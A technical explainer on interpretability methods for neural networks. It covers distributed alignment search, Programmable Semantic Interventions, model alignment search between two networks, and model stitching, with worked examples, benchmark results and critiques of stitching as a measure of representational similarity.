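- whether it is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper bound, as separate variables
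- the midpoint of the bracket, which the model then compares with the price
- the bracket itself, as one variable

Swaps can distinguish these models. Suppose the base asks about $5.00 with a bracket from $3.00 to $8.00, and the source asks about $2.00 with a bracket from $4.00 to $9.00. Swapping in the source's value for "above the lower bound" should change the base's answer from yes to no. Swapping in the source's bracket should leave the answer at yes, because $5.00 lies in both brackets.

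The highest IIA was 0.90 for the lower-bound model, 0.86 for the model with both bounds, 0.70 for the midpoint model and 0.72 for the bracket model. Random rotations scored about 0.50 for the first two and 0.60 for the other two, so Alpaca's internal activity fits the boundary checks much better than the midpoint or bracket models. At one layer and position where the model with both bounds scored 0.83, a random rotation scored 0.53. Scores were high shortly after the price, dropped over the next four positions and rose again at the last position, which suggests that later layers copy the result there before Alpaca answers. In successful runs, each variable needed only 5% to 10% of the coordinates.

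The experimenters then froze a rotation trained on one bracket ($5.49 to $8.49) and tested it on another ($2.51 to $5.51). The highest IIA was 0.94 on the old bracket and 0.95 on the new one. Adding irrelevant text before the instruction, or asking for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no", lowered the highest score only to 0.83. With the new answer words, IIA fell in the last few layers at the final position, presumably because the aligned subspace there had become mixed with the specific word that Alpaca was about to output. These transfers are stronger evidence than the original scores, because a rotation that merely pushed Alpaca towards "yes" or "no" would probably not work for "True" and "False".

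### DAS on shared benchmarks

Most early studies of DAS used their own tasks and baselines. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a common benchmark for interpretability methods, with fixed pairs of inputs and a private test set. In one part, each method must find a given causal variable in a language model. Mueller and colleagues conclude that DAS performs best there, and that sparse autoencoders do no better than the original neurons. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses an activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, without being told which variables matter.

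Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, reproduce the benchmark's published scores and add a random subspace for comparison. The table gives IIA in percent for Gemma 2, a 2-billion-parameter language model. Each cell shows the mean over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The variables are the position of the correct option in two sets of multiple-choice questions, the carry digit in addition, and the continent of a city. The last comes from RAVEL, a dataset that tests whether a method can change one attribute of a city without changing the others.

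| Part of the activation exchanged | Position, simple questions | Position, science questions | Carry | Continent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 44 (77) | 43 (74) | 29 (35) | 48 (62) |
| Random subspace | 33 (33) | 33 (33) | 26 (26) | 61 (62) |
| Selected neurons | 63 (84) | 63 (80) | 33 (43) | 66 (71) |
| Selected autoencoder features | 51 (65) | 54 (70) | 32 (44) | 64 (72) |
| DAS subspace | 77 (93) | 76 (88) | 31 (35) | 75 (85) |

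DAS clearly outperforms a random subspace on the position of the correct option. The random subspace scores 33% on the simple questions because in one of the three types of pair, the base and source differ only in their option labels, so the answer should stay the same. On the continent variable, half the test pairs are about a different attribute and also require no change. DAS's mean of 75% is therefore only a modest improvement on the random subspace's 61%. The margins are even smaller for a city's country (57% against 50%) and language (62% against 55%).

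DAS did not find the carry in Gemma 2, where selected neurons scored slightly higher. In Llama 3.1 8B, DAS scored highest among the published methods, with 54% on average and 65% at the best layer. Muratore and Mathis note that versions of the benchmark paper disagree about the addition scores, and they quote the version they could reproduce. Scores for the carry also depend on the scoring rule. At one layer, a subspace from their own method scored 46% when the model had to write out the expected sum, but 71% when the rule compared only the sum with the carry and the sum without it, where guessing would score 50%.

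In a 2025 competition that used the same benchmark, one team entered the part on causal variables and achieved significant gains with low-dimensional and non-linear maps (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, 2025). Higher scores from non-linear maps are harder to interpret because such maps can do some of the computation themselves.

### Counterfactual labels from the network itself

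DAS needs an executable causal model to produce its counterfactual labels, so the experimenter has to write down an algorithm before studying the network. Muratore and Mathis point out that the score uses only this algorithm's output after the swap. In their method, Programmable Semantic Interventions (PSI), the experimenter provides a list of possible answers, one for each value of the variable, and a rule for how a swap should change the answer, and the rest comes from the network.

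In one of their examples, a multiple-choice question about the colour of coconuts labels its options X, C, P and A, and the second option is correct. The list is these four labels in order. Suppose the frozen model gives "C" a probability of 0.70 and each of the other three 0.05. Dividing by the total of 0.85 gives 0.82 for the second position and 0.06 for each of the others. Muratore and Mathis call these four values the model's reading. A source question has options K, B, Q and D, and the fourth is correct. Under the rule, the base should take on the source's reading, so after the swap the model should answer the coconut question with "A", the fourth label in that question.

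Training then works much as in DAS. PSI makes the same kind of swap, with P as the projection onto a learned subspace, and adjusts the subspace until the model's reading after the swap matches the target. Base and source inputs are paired at random. On the benchmark's simple multiple-choice questions, PSI found the position variable in Gemma 2 about as well as DAS, with a mean of 76% against the published 77%. On RAVEL, it did worse than DAS for all three attributes in both models tested.

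The published DAS runs used less data and training than PSI, so Muratore and Mathis retrained DAS with the same number of updates and examples as PSI. At one layer and position, the two methods then performed about equally well. Over three random starts, DAS scored 91.7% and three variants of PSI scored between 89.0% and 92.0%.

In the same experiments, the variety of the source inputs seems to matter more than how they are paired with base inputs, although this result comes from a single variable in one model. When Muratore and Mathis kept the benchmark's source inputs but shuffled which base each one went with, the score fell by 0.1 to 1.3 points. When they drew the sources from a less varied set, it fell by 5.6 points.

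Labels from the network also have an advantage when the network makes mistakes. Muratore and Mathis trained subspaces on 2,241 school science questions, of which Gemma 2 answered about 80% correctly, and then swapped activations between new questions. In 111 test pairs, the model had answered the source question wrongly, so a swap that carries the model's actual state should transfer the wrong choice. This happened in 86% of these pairs with PSI, in 79% when the training labels were the model's own top answers, and in 72% when they were the correct answers. On the benchmark's official score, which rewards correct answers, the subspace trained on correct answers scored slightly higher, 71.5% against 70.0%. The better choice of labels depends on whether the experimenter wants to explain how the model solves the task or what it does on every input, including its errors.

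PSI still requires a hypothesis about the variable, and some variables need more than a list of labels. For the carry, the experimenter has to compute both possible sums, which means solving the problem. For RAVEL, Muratore and Mathis had to ask the model a separate question about the source city's attribute. The equality task would be similarly difficult, because the source's final answer does not reveal whether its left pair is equal. The saving is greatest when the model's own answer reveals the variable.

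### Reusing a subspace on different inputs

A subspace that works on held-out pairs from the training format may fail on other formats. Muratore and Mathis trained subspaces for the position of the correct option on questions with uppercase labels, then froze them and changed the labels. With lowercase letters in both questions, every swap succeeded for both DAS and PSI. Swaps succeeded in 92% to 96% of pairs when only the source question had digits as labels, but in 45% to 49% when only the base question did, although Gemma 2 answered 95% of such base questions correctly without intervention. The model evidently does not rely on this subspace alone when the labels are digits.

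Reusing a learned subspace can also test whether a network handles different cases by the same mechanism. Boguraev and colleagues trained one-dimensional subspaces on grammatical constructions in one language and applied them to the same constructions in others, across fifteen languages and four models. They trained each subspace for only 100 steps of four examples. The subspaces had significantly more effect in other languages than on unrelated labels or other constructions. For example, a direction that switches an English verb between singular and plural also influences agreement in Italian. The effect was weaker between languages whose grammars differ more, so languages share the mechanism to different degrees.

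In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) used the same approach for statements about what is real, imagined, believed or past. Their prompts gave an object one colour in reality and another in, say, a painting. In a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, a DAS subspace of at most four dimensions controlled which colour the model named. Subspaces trained on one kind of context, such as a person's belief, also worked on other kinds, such as a past state or a hypothetical. This transfer was well above the level of a random subspace in models from three unrelated families, but Steele and colleagues trained a separate subspace for each model. Each network has its own coordinates and so needs its own map, whereas a rotation can carry over from English to Italian, or from beliefs to paintings, because all these inputs pass through the same network.

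## Model alignment search between two networks

With an alignment map for each of two networks, an experimenter can use the first map to read a value out of one network and the inverse of the second to write it into the other. This works only if both maps put the value in the same coordinates and in the same form. Model alignment search (MAS), which Grant introduced in January 2025 and revised that October, trains the two maps together to meet this condition.

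### One swap across two networks

The formula for a swap extends the one for DAS:

hᵢ′ = Qᵢ⁻¹[(I − Dᵢ) Qᵢ hᵢ,base + Dⱼ Qⱼ hⱼ,source]

Here i is the receiving network and j is the source network. Each network's activation passes through its own map into the shared coordinates, and Qᵢ⁻¹ turns the combined vector back into an activation of network i. If i and j are the same network, this is an ordinary DAS swap. (One printed version of the formula labels the source activation as network i's, but the accompanying text assigns it to network j.)

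Each map is a scalar times an orthogonal matrix, Qᵢ = sᵢUᵢ. The scalar accounts for networks that represent the same values at different scales. If one network's activations were three times as large as the other's, swapping with a rotation alone would give values three times too large or too small, depending on the direction of the swap. Only the ratio sⱼ/sᵢ affects a swap, so the scalar cancels when both activations come from the same network.

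We can work through a swap by hand with two small networks. Network A is the AND network from the earlier sections, which rotates its inputs by 20 degrees. Network B computes the same function but rotates its inputs by 50 degrees:

g₁ = x₁ cos 50° − x₂ sin 50°

g₂ = x₁ sin 50° + x₂ cos 50°

It outputs True if −0.123g₁ + 1.409g₂ > 1.5. Apart from rounding, this weighted sum equals x₁ + x₂, so it is 2 for (1, 1) and at most 1 for the other three inputs.

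With (1, 0) as the source input in A and (0, 1) as the base input in B, the causal model combines the source's first value with the base's second. Both are 1, so the counterfactual label is True.

Copying the first neuron directly from A to B does not produce this answer. A's activation on the source is (0.94, 0.34), and B's on the base is (−0.77, 0.64). Replacing B's first neuron with A's gives (0.94, 0.64). The weighted sum is then −0.12 + 0.91 = 0.79, so B outputs False.

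With alignment maps, the swap goes as follows.

1. Q_A turns A's activation by −20 degrees, which gives (1, 0).
2. Q_B turns B's activation by −50 degrees, which gives (0, 1).
3. Copying the first coordinate from A into B gives (1, 1).
4. Q_B⁻¹ turns this point by 50 degrees, which gives the activation (−0.123, 1.409).
5. The weighted sum is 0.02 + 1.99 = 2.00, above the threshold of 1.5, so B answers True.

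The same maps also work from B to A. With (1, 0) as the source input in B and (0, 1) as the base input in A, the combined point is again (1, 1). A's map turns it back into (0.60, 1.28), whose sum, 1.88, exceeds A's threshold of 1.8.

### Networks of different widths

The two networks' activations can differ in size because only the aligned subspace is transferred, and it must have the same number of dimensions in both. Suppose the source network's activations have four values, the receiving network's have six, and the aligned subspace has two dimensions. After masking, the source vector is (a, b, 0, 0) and the base vector is (0, 0, c, d, e, f). We pad the source vector with two zeros and add the vectors to get (a, b, c, d, e, f). If the source network is wider, we drop its extra zeros instead. The aligned subspace can have no more dimensions than the narrower network's activations.

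An LSTM maintains two state vectors, which Grant joins into one activation before a swap. In these experiments, each vector has 64 numbers, so the joined activation has 128, the same as a GRU's.

For a large language model, learning a complete rotation is wasteful because a swap uses only the directions that span the aligned subspace. A rotation of 4,096 dimensions has almost 17 million entries, whereas 128 directions in the same space need about 524,000. Grant therefore also gives a version that learns only those directions:

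hᵢ′ = hᵢ,base + Fᵢ(Fⱼᵀhⱼ,source − Fᵢᵀhᵢ,base)

The columns of Fᵢ are n perpendicular unit vectors in network i's activation space. Multiplying the source activation by Fⱼᵀ gives n values, and multiplying the base activation by Fᵢᵀ gives the n values that they will replace. The intervention subtracts the second set from the first, multiplies the result by Fᵢ, and adds it to the base activation. To keep the columns perpendicular during training, Grant uses the Gram–Schmidt process, which takes each vector in turn, subtracts its projections onto the earlier ones and rescales the remainder to unit length. On GRUs that perform the counting task, this version and the full rotation gave comparable IIA.

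### Training in all four directions

Two networks allow four directions of exchange: from A into B, from B into A, and within each network. MAS trains on all of them. In the counting experiments, Grant runs the receiving network to a random point in one sequence and the source network to a random point in another, makes the swap, and lets the receiving network predict the rest. For receiving network i and source network j, the loss is

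Lᵢⱼ = −(1/N) · Σₖ (1/Sₖ) · Σₛ log pᵢ(xₛ*)

The outer sum runs over N swaps and the inner sum over the tokens from the swap to the end of the counterfactual sequence, which has length Sₖ. The probability pᵢ is the one that the receiving network assigns to the expected token xₛ* after the swap. The total loss is the average over directions:

L = ¼(L_AA + L_AB + L_BA + L_BB)

Gradient descent adjusts only the two maps, since both networks stay frozen. Grant uses 10,000 swaps for training and 1,000 for validation and testing, and each training step uses 512 swaps in each direction. The aligned subspace usually has 16 or 32 dimensions, whichever gives the better result. Because each network has one map, the number of maps grows more slowly as networks are added than in model stitching, which learns a separate map for each pair.

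Swaps within a network matter even when the aim is to compare two networks, as the AND networks show. The table gives the percentage of swaps that succeed when we try to exchange the first input, again calculated by hand over all sixteen pairs of inputs.

| Coordinate exchanged | Within A | From B into A | From A into B | Within B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron in both networks | 94 | 81 | 75 | 75 |
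| First neuron in A, first rotated coordinate in B | 94 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| First rotated coordinate in both networks | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In the middle row, every swap between the networks succeeds, although A's first neuron still mixes the two inputs. B supplies A with a clean 1 or 0, so A's mixing has no effect on swaps from B. In the other direction, A supplies 0.60 instead of 1 when its source input is (1, 1). This is still enough for B, whose threshold is only 1.5, because adding a second input of 1 from the base gives 1.60. A has a higher threshold, and the swap within A fails on the pair from the earlier section, with base (0, 1) and source (1, 1). Testing only swaps between the networks would therefore not have revealed that the alignment fails to isolate the first input in A.

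Leaving other swap directions out of training can cause larger failures. When Grant trained maps only on swaps into one of two counting GRUs, swaps into the other did not reach a high IIA, and raising it required an additional loss.

### Why Grant reports the worst direction

Unless stated otherwise, the IIA that Grant reports for a pair of networks is the lowest of the four directions, because an average could conceal that one network has less information than the other. For example, suppose network A counts from 1 to 20 and stores the number of complete fours and the remainder in perpendicular subspaces. Network B only has to produce as many responses as the remainder, and stores only the remainder. Swaps from A into B can succeed, as can swaps within each network. But B has no information that distinguishes counts of 3, 7, 11, 15 and 19. If B's contribution always implies the same number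 of fours, swaps into A can succeed for at most four of the twenty counts. With equally common counts, the four scores would be 100%, 100%, 100% and at most 20%. The average could be as high as 80%, which would suggest substantial agreement, but the minimum shows that the two networks do not share the count.

Test scores vary by chance, so reporting the lowest of the four biases the result slightly downward. If the true success rate were 90% in every direction and each test had 1,000 independent swaps, the lowest score would average about 89%. The lowest score also does not show which direction failed. If swaps within A succeed only 40% of the time, the reported score cannot exceed 40%, even if the problem is only in A's own alignment. A reader needs all four scores to distinguish this case from a mismatch between the networks.

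### Exchanging all relevant information or one variable

An experimenter can use MAS to exchange either everything in the activation that affects behaviour or just one named variable. These two main uses differ only in the counterfactual labels.

The counting task illustrates the difference between exchanging all the relevant information and exchanging only the count. Each sequence consists of demonstration tokens, a trigger token, as many response tokens as demonstration tokens, and an end token. Suppose the source network has read five demonstration tokens but not the trigger. The receiving network has read three demonstration tokens and the trigger and has produced one response, so it has two left. If the intervention exchanges all the relevant information, the receiving network should behave as though it had read five demonstration tokens but not the trigger. If it exchanges only the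 count, the receiving network should still be in the response phase, but with five responses left.

Exchanging all the information that affects behaviour requires no hypothesis about intermediate variables. The shared coordinates contain one block for this information and another for the rest, and the counterfactual label is the continuation of the source sequence. This use of MAS is the closest to model stitching. Success shows that one network can use the other's state, but not that either represents the count separately from the phase of the task. The aligned subspace may also contain irrelevant activity, because the loss does not penalise activity that leaves the predictions unharmed. Grant acknowledges that MAS cannot guarantee the removal of this activity, and limits the problem by looking for aligned subspaces with few dimensions.

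To exchange one variable, the experimenter has to specify what should stay the same, which lets them compare networks whose inputs and outputs have little in common. Grant trained GRUs on arithmetic sequences such as "3 4 + 3 = 7 , + 11 = 18 , − 5 = 13". The first number is the number of operations, and the second is the starting value. At the first comma, two operations remain and the running total is 7. If we copy the number of remaining operations into a counting GRU in its response phase, it should produce exactly two more responses.

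For the reverse swap, suppose a counting GRU has one response left and the arithmetic GRU has just finished the first of three operations, "3 + 5 = 8". Copying the value 1 from the counting GRU should leave the arithmetic GRU with one more operation instead of two. If the next operation is "+ 1", it should output 9 and then an end token instead of a comma. The 9 would show that the swap left the running total intact. Each network still produces its own kind of tokens because the swap changes only the hidden state. The swap works only for values that both networks use. A count of 15, for example, has no counterpart in the arithmetic task, which has at most ten operations.

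The definition of the variable is part of the hypothesis being tested. Grant also trained GRUs to produce a number of responses equal to the remainder when the number of demonstration tokens is divided by four. Here the count variable is the full number of tokens until the trigger, and the number of responses left afterwards. If the remainder GRU receives a count of 7 from an ordinary counting GRU before the trigger, it should later produce three responses. A network that stored only the remainder from the beginning could solve the task perfectly and still fail an exchange based on this definition.

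### Swapping at every position

Swapping activations at one position can transfer a count between recurrent networks, but not into a small transformer that recomputes the count at every step. In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) prove that a transformer which updates a running state token by token needs a new attention layer for every update. At each layer, a position can use only what the previous layer computed at other positions, so the state can advance by just one token per layer. A two-layer transformer therefore cannot update a running count over twenty tokens.

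Grant and colleagues tested this by replacing the whole first-layer activation at the latest position with one from another sequence. In about 96% of runs, the transformer continued as it would have without the swap. If replacing the whole activation has almost no effect, no alignment map could transfer a count through that position.

Stepwise MAS instead applies the swap formula at every position from the start of the sequence up to a chosen one. If the source has processed five demonstration tokens, the receiving transformer gets the source's translated activation at each of those positions and can recompute the count from these activations. If the base sequence is too short, Grant extends it with response tokens. These tokens can affect the result because the part of each activation outside the aligned subspace still comes from the base.

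A successful stepwise swap is weaker evidence for a shared count than a successful swap at one position. Grant uses the stepwise variant when comparing input embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before any further processing. Within one network, swapping the complete embeddings up to some position is equivalent to replacing the start of the input with the source's tokens, so the network must behave as if it had read those tokens. Between two networks, a successful swap shows that the maps turn one network's token embeddings into vectors that have the right effect in the other, so that a demonstration token, for example, still acts as a demonstration token. This can happen without either network having computed a count at that layer.

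### What an orthogonal map assumes

Restricting the maps to rotations with a single scaling factor makes one assumption about each network separately and another about the pair.

With an orthogonal map, the aligned subspace in each network has to be perpendicular to the subspaces that hold everything else that matters. Suppose a network's activation is x₁a + x₂b, where a and b are unit vectors at an angle of 60 degrees, and we want to exchange x₁ through a single direction. If we choose a, we read x₁ + 0.5x₂, so the swap also adds half of any difference in x₂ to x₁. If we choose the direction perpendicular to b, we read x₁ without interference, but increasing x₁ by 1 along that direction also lowers x₂ by 0.5. An orthogonal map reads and writes along the same direction, so it always makes at least one of these errors. A general linear map can avoid both by reading along one direction and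 writing along another.

Such interference occurs in trained networks. Grant and colleagues found counting GRUs in which an orthogonal map could not isolate the count well but a more general linear map could. The assumption is probably less restrictive in wide networks, because random directions tend to be closer to perpendicular in higher dimensions. The cosine of the angle between two random directions in d dimensions typically has a magnitude of about 1/√d, which is 0.22 for 20 dimensions and 0.09 for 128. Grant and colleagues found that wider GRUs tended to reach higher IIA with orthogonal maps. They suggest that nearly perpendicular subspaces may be the reason, but they did not test this.

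The values must form the same shape in both networks' aligned subspaces, up to rotation, reflection and overall size. If the counts are evenly spaced along a line in one network but the larger counts are closer together in the other, no single scaling factor can match them all. The maps also contain no constant shift, so the values must have the same arrangement around the origin.

However, an interchange intervention can produce the right output even when the aligned activations differ. In the AND networks, B's output stayed the same when 0.60 from A replaced 1, because the difference did not move B's weighted sum across the threshold. A high IIA shows that the two encodings match closely enough for the outputs tested, which may be a much looser match when the output is True or False than when it is one of twenty counts.

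## How model stitching differs

Model stitching, an older technique than MAS, transfers an entire activation from one network to another, whereas MAS usually transfers only part of one. The experimenter runs the source network up to some layer, passes the activation through a learned map, and feeds the result into the later layers of the receiving network. Both networks stay frozen. There is no base input, because the mapped activation replaces all of the receiving network's own activation. If the combined network performs about as well as the receiving network does alone, the experimenter counts the two layers as similar.

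Lenc and Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015 to compare image classifiers. In 2021, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak used it to measure similarity, as did Csiszárik and colleagues. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) reports that both groups could stitch together networks trained on the same task under different settings with very little loss. This suggested that successful networks arrive at similar representations. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (Insulla, Huang and Rosasco, 2025) reports that Bansal and colleagues found this even between a network trained with labels and one trained without them.

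### What the map learns to match

T is the map, h_s is the source network's activation on an input, and h_r is the receiving network's own activation on the same input. Experimenters train T towards one of three targets.

| Target | What training minimises | Usual name |
|---|---|---|
| The correct label | Cross-entropy between the stitched network's output and the label | Task loss matching or hard-label matching |
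| Another network's output | Cross-entropy between the stitched network's output and that output | Soft-label matching |
| The receiving network's activation | The distance between T(h_s) and h_r | Direct matching |

Soft-label matching usually trains the stitched network to reproduce the receiving network's outputs. Grant instead trains it to reproduce the source network's behaviour, because this is also the counterfactual label when MAS exchanges all the relevant information. For a linear map, direct matching has an exact least-squares solution. The other two targets need gradient descent, and *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) points out that its randomness can make the resulting scores unstable.

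Model stitching trains its map on labels, so information that doesn't help predict the label has no influence on the score. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* proves that this training amounts to minimising the information about the label that h_r could still add once h_s is known, given the kinds of map allowed.

### Why a stitch succeeds more easily than a swap

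A MAS swap leaves the rest of the base activation in place, so the imported values must work with what the base input produced there. A stitch replaces the whole activation, so it only needs to produce one activation per answer that makes the later layers give that answer, even if the receiving network's own activations for that answer vary widely.

A stitch can also draw on parts of the source activation that the source network itself ignores. Grant shows this by rewriting a stitch in the rotated coordinates z = Qh, where one block holds everything that affects behaviour and another holds the rest. If a matrix W maps h_s exactly to h_r, then

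z_r = Q_r W Q_s⁻¹ z_s = X z_s

and the first behaviourally relevant coordinate of the receiving network is

z_r,1 = X₁₁ z_s,1 + X₁₂ z_s,2 + … + X₁d z_s,d

The sum includes all d coordinates of the source, even those in its behavioural null space, and training does not force the null-space coefficients to be zero. In a MAS swap, each coordinate of the aligned subspace receives only the matching coordinate from the source.

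The AND network from the earlier sections, network A, shows how this can mislead. Suppose network C holds the same two inputs unrotated in its two neurons and outputs True if the second neuron exceeds 0.5, regardless of the first input. We stitch A into C with the map T(h) = (0, h₂ − h₁). For the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), C's second neuron receives 0, −0.60, 1.28 and 0.68, so C's output is correct for all four. But A's output depends only on h₁ + h₂, and the stitch uses only the difference h₂ − h₁, which is A's null space.

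MAS can detect this if the aligned subspace is narrow. Suppose we align the difference in A with C's second neuron, and require the receiving network to answer as it would on the source input. Swaps into C succeed and swaps into A have no effect, whichever network they come from, so A always keeps its answer to the base input. That answer is the expected one in only 10 of the 16 pairs, or 62.5%. By hand calculation, no other single direction in A passes all four kinds of swap either.

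With two dimensions, however, the swaps no longer detect that A and C differ. Rotating A's activation by −20 degrees gives exactly C's activation, so every swap succeeds in every direction, even though the two networks compute different functions and use different information.

### Two dimensions against four

Grant compared the methods on the counting GRUs. Stitching was almost perfect with a map of rank 2, whose output can vary in only two independent directions, whereas DAS and MAS needed about four dimensions. A more flexible stitching map does not explain the difference, because Grant restricted the stitching maps in the same way as the MAS maps.

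DAS involves only one network, so the extra dimensions can't be due to a mismatch between two. They are probably needed because a smaller swap leaves some of the base's state in place. If the information that controls behaviour occupies four dimensions and the swap replaces only two, the other two still carry the base's state and can conflict with the new values. A rank-2 stitch overwrites the entire hidden state, so this conflict can't arise. The scoring also slightly favours stitching, because Grant reports stitching results only for the direction in which the stitch was trained, but reports the worst of four directions for MAS.

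If the aligned subspace is the entire activation, nothing of the base remains and the MAS formula reduces to

hᵢ′ = Qᵢ⁻¹ Qⱼ hⱼ,source

This is a stitch with the single map T = Qᵢ⁻¹Qⱼ. Conversely, any invertible stitch of this restricted form is a full-width MAS alignment in which one network's map is the identity. For two networks of equal width, the methods then differ only in how they are trained and scored.

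With three or more networks, MAS also requires the maps between networks to be consistent, even at full width. Mapping from network 1 to network 2 and then to network 3 gives the same result as mapping directly from 1 to 3, because Q₃⁻¹Q₂Q₂⁻¹Q₁ = Q₃⁻¹Q₁. Separately trained stitches need not agree in this way. MAS also needs only n maps for n networks, while stitching every pair needs n(n − 1) one-way stitches or n(n − 1)/2 invertible maps.

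| Networks compared | MAS maps | One-way stitches | Invertible pairwise maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | 90 | 45 |

Grant's method reduces the number of maps but not the number of directions in which activations are swapped. Its loss averages over all n² ordered pairs of n networks, so ten networks would still require swaps in 100 directions. Grant has tested the method only on pairs of networks, and notes that adding more could either worsen the alignment or help isolate what the networks share.

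### High scores where similarity is doubtful

In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) trained 16 small ResNets, which are image classifiers built from a series of blocks. Each had more than 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They stitched all 256 ordered pairs of networks, from every block of the source into every block of the receiver. A source layer could be stitched with high accuracy into every receiving layer at the same relative depth or earlier, however far apart the two were. They had expected each layer to match one or two layers at a similar depth. Stitches between trained and untrained networks mostly failed, so the maps were not powerful enough to solve the task on their own.

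One possible explanation is that later layers keep only the category, which is all a stitch has to pass on. Hernandez and colleagues also suggest that the stitch may "hack" the receiver by giving it an unusual activation that happens to produce the right answer. To test this, they measured how far the stitched activations were from the receiver's own, using stitches trained by direct matching as a baseline. The distances were usually larger for stitches trained on labels, as the hypothesis predicts, but by less than they had hoped, so they regard the test as inconclusive.

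Balogh and Jelasity tested a weaker requirement, that the layer most similar to a given layer within a single network should be that layer itself. They trained ten ResNets and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, stitched each network to itself at every pair of layers, and recorded which layer scored highest for each layer. They also checked whether each layer best matched its counterpart in a network trained from a different starting point. The table gives the percentage of layers for which each method picked the expected one. Both stitching methods are scored by the accuracy of the stitched network.

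| Method | Same network, ResNet | Same network, transformer | Two networks, ResNet | Two networks, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stitching on labels | 64 | 24 | 35 | 10 |
| Stitching by direct matching | 100 | 100 | 66 | 12 |
| CKA | 100 | 100 | 96 | 35 |
| Random choice | 12.5 | 8 | 12.5 | 8 |

(The last row is one in eight or one in twelve because the two architectures have eight and twelve blocks.) Some of the failures of label-trained stitching may come from near-ties, since a tiny difference can decide the winner when many layers score close to the maximum. But a measure that scores distant layers almost as high as a layer paired with itself provides little evidence about which layers correspond. Training also contributed to the failure, because each map started from the direct-matching solution, which here is the identity, and training on labels moved it away. The next section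 covers Balogh and Jelasity's evidence that it moved towards activations the receiver doesn't normally produce.

A more basic objection is that two layers can stitch well even though they encode different information. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, trained one classifier to recognise handwritten digits on randomly coloured backgrounds and another to recognise the background colour behind random digits. They then trained stitches on images where each digit always had the same background colour. At every layer they tried, stitching the colour network into the digit network gave higher accuracy than the digit network achieved alone.

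The colour network in that experiment might have passed on some information about shape, since its inputs contained digits. Smith and colleagues therefore stitched a network trained on plain patches of colour into one trained on grey digits, assigning each colour to a digit class. Given only colour patches, the stitched network reached 100% accuracy at every layer, compared with 99.0% for the digit network on its own task.

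They then removed the source network. They drew ten random vectors, one per class, and added noise to create thousands of artificial activations around each. Stitched into a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, these scored below 5% at the two earliest points, 97% before the third block and 100% from there on. Accuracy also rose at later points when they stitched an ImageNet network into a birdsong classifier, assigning ten categories of photograph to ten bird species. It was 15% at the earliest point and 88% just before the final layer, compared with the birdsong network's 78% on its own task.

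Smith and colleagues favour an explanation based on clustering. If the source's activations form ten well-separated clusters, a linear map can often send each cluster to a place where the receiver gives the desired label. Stitching accuracy fell when they added more noise to the artificial clusters. Their first colour experiment followed the original procedure of Bansal and colleagues, who trained stitches on the receiver's own task, and the score still failed to distinguish a network that relied on colour from one that relied on shape. To exclude leaked information, other experiments trained the stitch on an arbitrary pairing of colours with digits or photographs with birds. Smith and colleagues accept that this departs from the original procedure, and a defender of stitching could object to those experiments for that reason.

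Insulla and colleagues prove a result in the opposite direction, that similar geometry can guarantee a good stitch. Under certain smoothness conditions, they bound the error that stitching adds in terms of kernel alignment, a measure closely related to CKA. The bound does not show that a good stitch implies similar geometry, and the random clusters suggest that it does not.

A failed stitch is also hard to interpret. Balogh and Jelasity think that when label-trained stitching fails, it can still be evidence that two layers are not functionally similar, because even such a permissive method failed to connect them. Smith and colleagues caution that training may have missed a good map. They trained their larger stitches for only 20 passes through the data and did not tune the settings.

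### Stricter forms of stitching

Direct matching prevents the stitching layer from producing activations that give the right output without matching the target network's own. It scores perfectly within a single network, as expected, because the identity map reproduces the layer exactly. In the more informative comparison between networks, direct matching was much better than label training for ResNets but barely above chance for transformers. Balogh and Jelasity also tested whether direct matching's scores fall when a linear probe finds less task information in an activation. Across three datasets and both architectures, the rank correlations were between 0.86 and 0.98.

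Direct matching can err in the other direction, because it penalises every difference between T(h_s) and h_r, including differences in the receiver's behavioural null space. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2026) therefore proposes functional latent alignment, which matches activations at every layer from the stitched one to the last before the output and divides each error by the size of the target. If later layers remove a difference, it counts only at the layers before they remove it.

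But even with a better training target, stitching can show high similarity between networks that use different information. Athanasiadis and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 images in which the colour of one added pixel revealed the category, and stitched it into a network trained on normal images. All their training targets, including direct matching and functional latent alignment, gave high similarity in the deeper layers.

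Their remedy is to train the stitch on artificial images. They make one for each training image by starting from random noise and adjusting it until the source network's activation is almost the same as on the original. The training target is the receiving network's own response to the artificial image. They then test the stitch on ordinary images.

Suppose the source responds only to colour and the receiver only to shape. A red 3 and a formless red patch produce the same activation in the source but different responses in the receiver, so a stitch trained to reproduce the receiver's response to the patch will give the wrong response to the 3. If the receiver is insensitive to the same differences as the source, training on the patch instead of the 3 does no harm. The training target must come from the receiver. With fixed labels, the stitch would get almost the same activation and the same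 label for the patch as for the 3, so the replacement would change nothing.

With this "invariance-aware" training, the similarity of the pixel network quickly fell to chance, while networks that differed only in their random starting point lost less similarity. The method also greatly reduced the use of cues that neither network had seen before the stitch was trained. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no independent standard of functional similarity to check these scores against, and they tested only image classifiers. Because the method uses artificial images, a low score also does not necessarily mean that two networks use different information on natural images. They may treat all natural images alike and still respond differently to images made from noise.

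### Which criticisms also apply to MAS

Hernandez and colleagues found that stitching into earlier layers succeeded and stitching into later ones did not. MAS requires exchange in both directions, and Grant reports the score for the worst one, so such pairs of layers would probably score low. MAS also swaps activations within each network, which makes it harder to use the null space, although networks A and C show that this safeguard depends on the aligned subspace being narrow. Like label-trained stitching, though, MAS is trained on outputs, so it can still map to activations that the receiving network would never produce itself.

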